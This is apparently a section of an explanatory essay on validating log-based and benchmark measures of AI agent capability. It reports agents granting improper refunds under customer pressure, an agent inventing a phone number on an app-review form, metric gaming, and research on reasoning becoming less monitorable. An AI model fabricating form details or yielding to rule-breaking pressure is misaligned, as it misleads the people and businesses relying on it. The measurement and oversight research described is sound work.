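The τ-Bench audit gives an example of a second quality that a single score doesn't show. From the 25 sound tasks, Kirgis and colleagues picked 13 in which the simulated customer presses the agent to break the rules, and counted how often each agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in.

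The models, tasks and harness were the same for both measures, so none of the earlier explanations can account for this. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that some models that look capable on τ-Bench would probably fail badly with hostile customers. The estimate of a fourfold difference comes from only 13 tasks with simulated customers, and nobody checked it against real customers. Even so, an airline would want to know which kind of mistake its agent makes, which pass^5 doesn't measure.

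### What long projects reveal

Sometimes both scores miss an ability because the model had no chance to show it. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue for testing agents on a few long, messy projects, usually in real settings. In these tests, people may help an agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and evaluators study the log instead of calculating an average.

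Benchmarks leave out such projects partly because of cost. An Anthropic experiment in which agents built a C compiler cost about $20,000, so nobody is likely to repeat it hundreds of times. Benchmark tasks also need precise instructions and automatic grading, which rules out much of what people do at work. An agent may also fail a whole task because of a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, even though a person could solve it in seconds.

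In their own first project, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in the OpenClaw harness, to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They were mainly interested in the work beyond coding, which included signing the app, publishing a privacy policy, filling out Apple's forms and dealing with the review. It had its own virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. The researchers told the agent they were evaluating it and would count unnecessary requests for help.

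The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. Kapoor and colleagues' essay on the project lists five human interventions. Four came from Apple's rules or problems with the setup, such as a crash that required a restart. The fifth was avoidable and happened because the agent couldn't find login details that the team had already given it. The agent also invented a phone number for the review form, and the team noticed this only later. The app works well, apart from a sound switch that does nothing.

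A simple score based on the logs would have been misleading about much of this run. It would have counted five interventions against the model, although only one was its fault, and put the task's length at ten days, nearly all of which was waiting. The run cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app cost only $25. The agent spent the rest checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, it changed how it made these checks, which cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3, so even the cost per hour would depend on which part of the run the analyst measured.

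The project shows that this agent could get a simple app published with the documented help. It doesn't show how often the agent would succeed, or whether another model would do better, since two runs of the same model might differ more than two models do. It also doesn't show that the agent could have finished alone. The team had also spent about eight hours preparing the setup and done two practice runs.

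### Why successes and failures set different bounds

A confirmed success sets a lower bound on ability. The analyst has to verify the result, rule out a leaked answer and record what people contributed. She can then say that the agent can do the task with this harness and this help, even if the average score in the logs is low.

A single success sets only a weak lower bound on reliability. With one success in one independent attempt, the 95% lower limit on the success rate is 5%, because an agent with that success rate would succeed in one attempt out of twenty. This limit applies only if the attempt was chosen in advance. If someone searches a million sessions for the best one, a success found that way gives almost no information about the success rate.

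The limit from failures is at least as weak. After n failures and no successes, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If an agent fails every attempt, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 78% after two attempts and about 3% after a hundred. This bound applies only to attempts of the same kind. A hundred failures with a missing tool are very little evidence of how the agent would perform with that tool.

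An experiment on AI research shows both problems. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and extra computing power for experiments. The unpublished papers' original authors graded the agents' papers and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

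Two rejections alone can't rule out a high success rate, but the trajectories are fairly good evidence of how the agents typically handled such work. The agents did all the engineering without help, then abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When automatic reviews criticised their papers, they mostly added caveats instead of trying something else. A repeat on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness, Codex, went much the same way.

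The experiment doesn't show the most the agents could have done. Both original runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent and hours left, so a harness that made the agents keep working might have helped. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the experiment, two of the researchers call the findings tentative and plan to test newer models and better harnesses. A reader commented below the essay that planning, budgeting and deciding when to stop may belong as much to the harness as to the model.

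### Changes that end a validation

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, treats a score as the result of a whole measuring system, which includes the model, the benchmark and its version, the prompts and harness, the computing budget, the scoring method and the date. Log scores also depend on the users. If any of these factors changes, the earlier agreement between the logs and a benchmark may no longer hold, so the analyst needs a test for each change.

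| Change | Test |
|---|---|
| A new model | Forecast its benchmark score from the logs before running the benchmark, then compare the error with earlier ones |
| New tools or a new harness | Run a fixed set of tasks with the same models before and after the change |
| New users or new kinds of request | Score an unchanged model in both periods |
| New prices or usage limits | Keep a small random group of users on the old terms and compare their requests and results with everyone else's |
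| A new labelling model or prompt | Relabel a stored sample and see whether the ranking changes |
| Developers optimising the logged measure | Compare it with results they can't train on, such as private tasks |

Prices affect what people ask for. After a price cut, users may bring more trivial requests and retry more often, which could change the success rate and the number of corrections even if the model stays the same.

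For new models, the analyst can compare old and new forecasting errors directly. In the earlier invented example of five models, the forecasts from logs missed by 2, 5, 6, 6 and 9 points. Suppose the same formula, without refitting, misses the next three models by 10, 12 and 15 points. The average error has then risen from 5.6 to 12.3 points. If nothing had changed, the three new errors would be the largest of the eight only one time in 56, so the old validation probably no longer holds. One new model wouldn't be enough evidence, because its error would be the largest of six by chance one time in six.

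The direction of the forecast errors is useful in deciding what to do. If the forecasts are all about 12 points too low, the log score may still rank models correctly, and refitting the formula may be enough. If some are far too high and others far too low, the features have probably stopped tracking the benchmark.

The benchmark can change too. Costa compared seven models' time horizons on two versions of METR's tasks. A doubling on the old version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, with a 95% interval of roughly 2.0 to 2.6. It would have remained a doubling if the new version had changed every horizon by the same factor. A company that put old and new horizons on one chart could mistake part of the new version's effect for progress.

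Detecting such changes takes more models than most analysts have. Costa estimates that with six or seven shared models, a comparison can reliably detect only a change of about 25% in the slope that relates the two versions. Detecting a 10% change would take roughly 23 to 31 models, although choosing models with a wide range of scores would reduce the number needed. The paper recommends rerunning a fixed panel of open-weight models. Anyone who keeps a copy of an open-weight model can run exactly the same model years later, while a company may alter or withdraw a model it offers only as a service.

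Optimisation is harder to detect because the log score may improve. Kapoor and colleagues warn that developers can optimise for any task precise enough to serve as a benchmark, and they can do the same with a precise log measure. If buyers start choosing agents by the share of edits that users accept, a developer could train its agent to make small, safe edits and avoid difficult repairs. Acceptance would rise, but the agent would fix fewer hard bugs. The analyst should also track something the developer can't easily target, such as success on private tasks or how often teams reverse an accepted change within a month. If acceptance keeps rising while these stay flat, it no longer measures capability as it did before.

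### When reasoning leaves the record

Some log features can lose their meaning even if nobody tries to game them. A score that counts planning or reflection in a model's written reasoning depends on the model writing down much of the thinking it needs. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a study from AISI, that many of the properties that let people follow what agents are doing are weakening, some faster than expected.

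AISI's tests included mathematics problems that models had to solve without writing out the steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (Ifeng Tech, 2026). The best earlier model in the tests had solved problems that would take about six minutes. On a broader set of tasks, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the model's time horizon without written reasoning is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The researchers had previously forecast that models might pass seven minutes by 2028.

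A stronger model might solve a routine bug with hardly any visible planning, while a weaker one writes out a page of it. A planning score could then fall as ability rises, or even rank the weaker model higher.

To test whether features based on written reasoning still help, the analyst can calculate the log score twice, once with all the features and once using only actions and their results, such as failed commands, repeated edits and passing tests, and then forecast the newest models' benchmark scores with both versions. If the version without written reasoning does as well or better, she can drop the reasoning features. If it does worse, the reasoning features still carry information, but she should repeat the comparison with each new generation of models.
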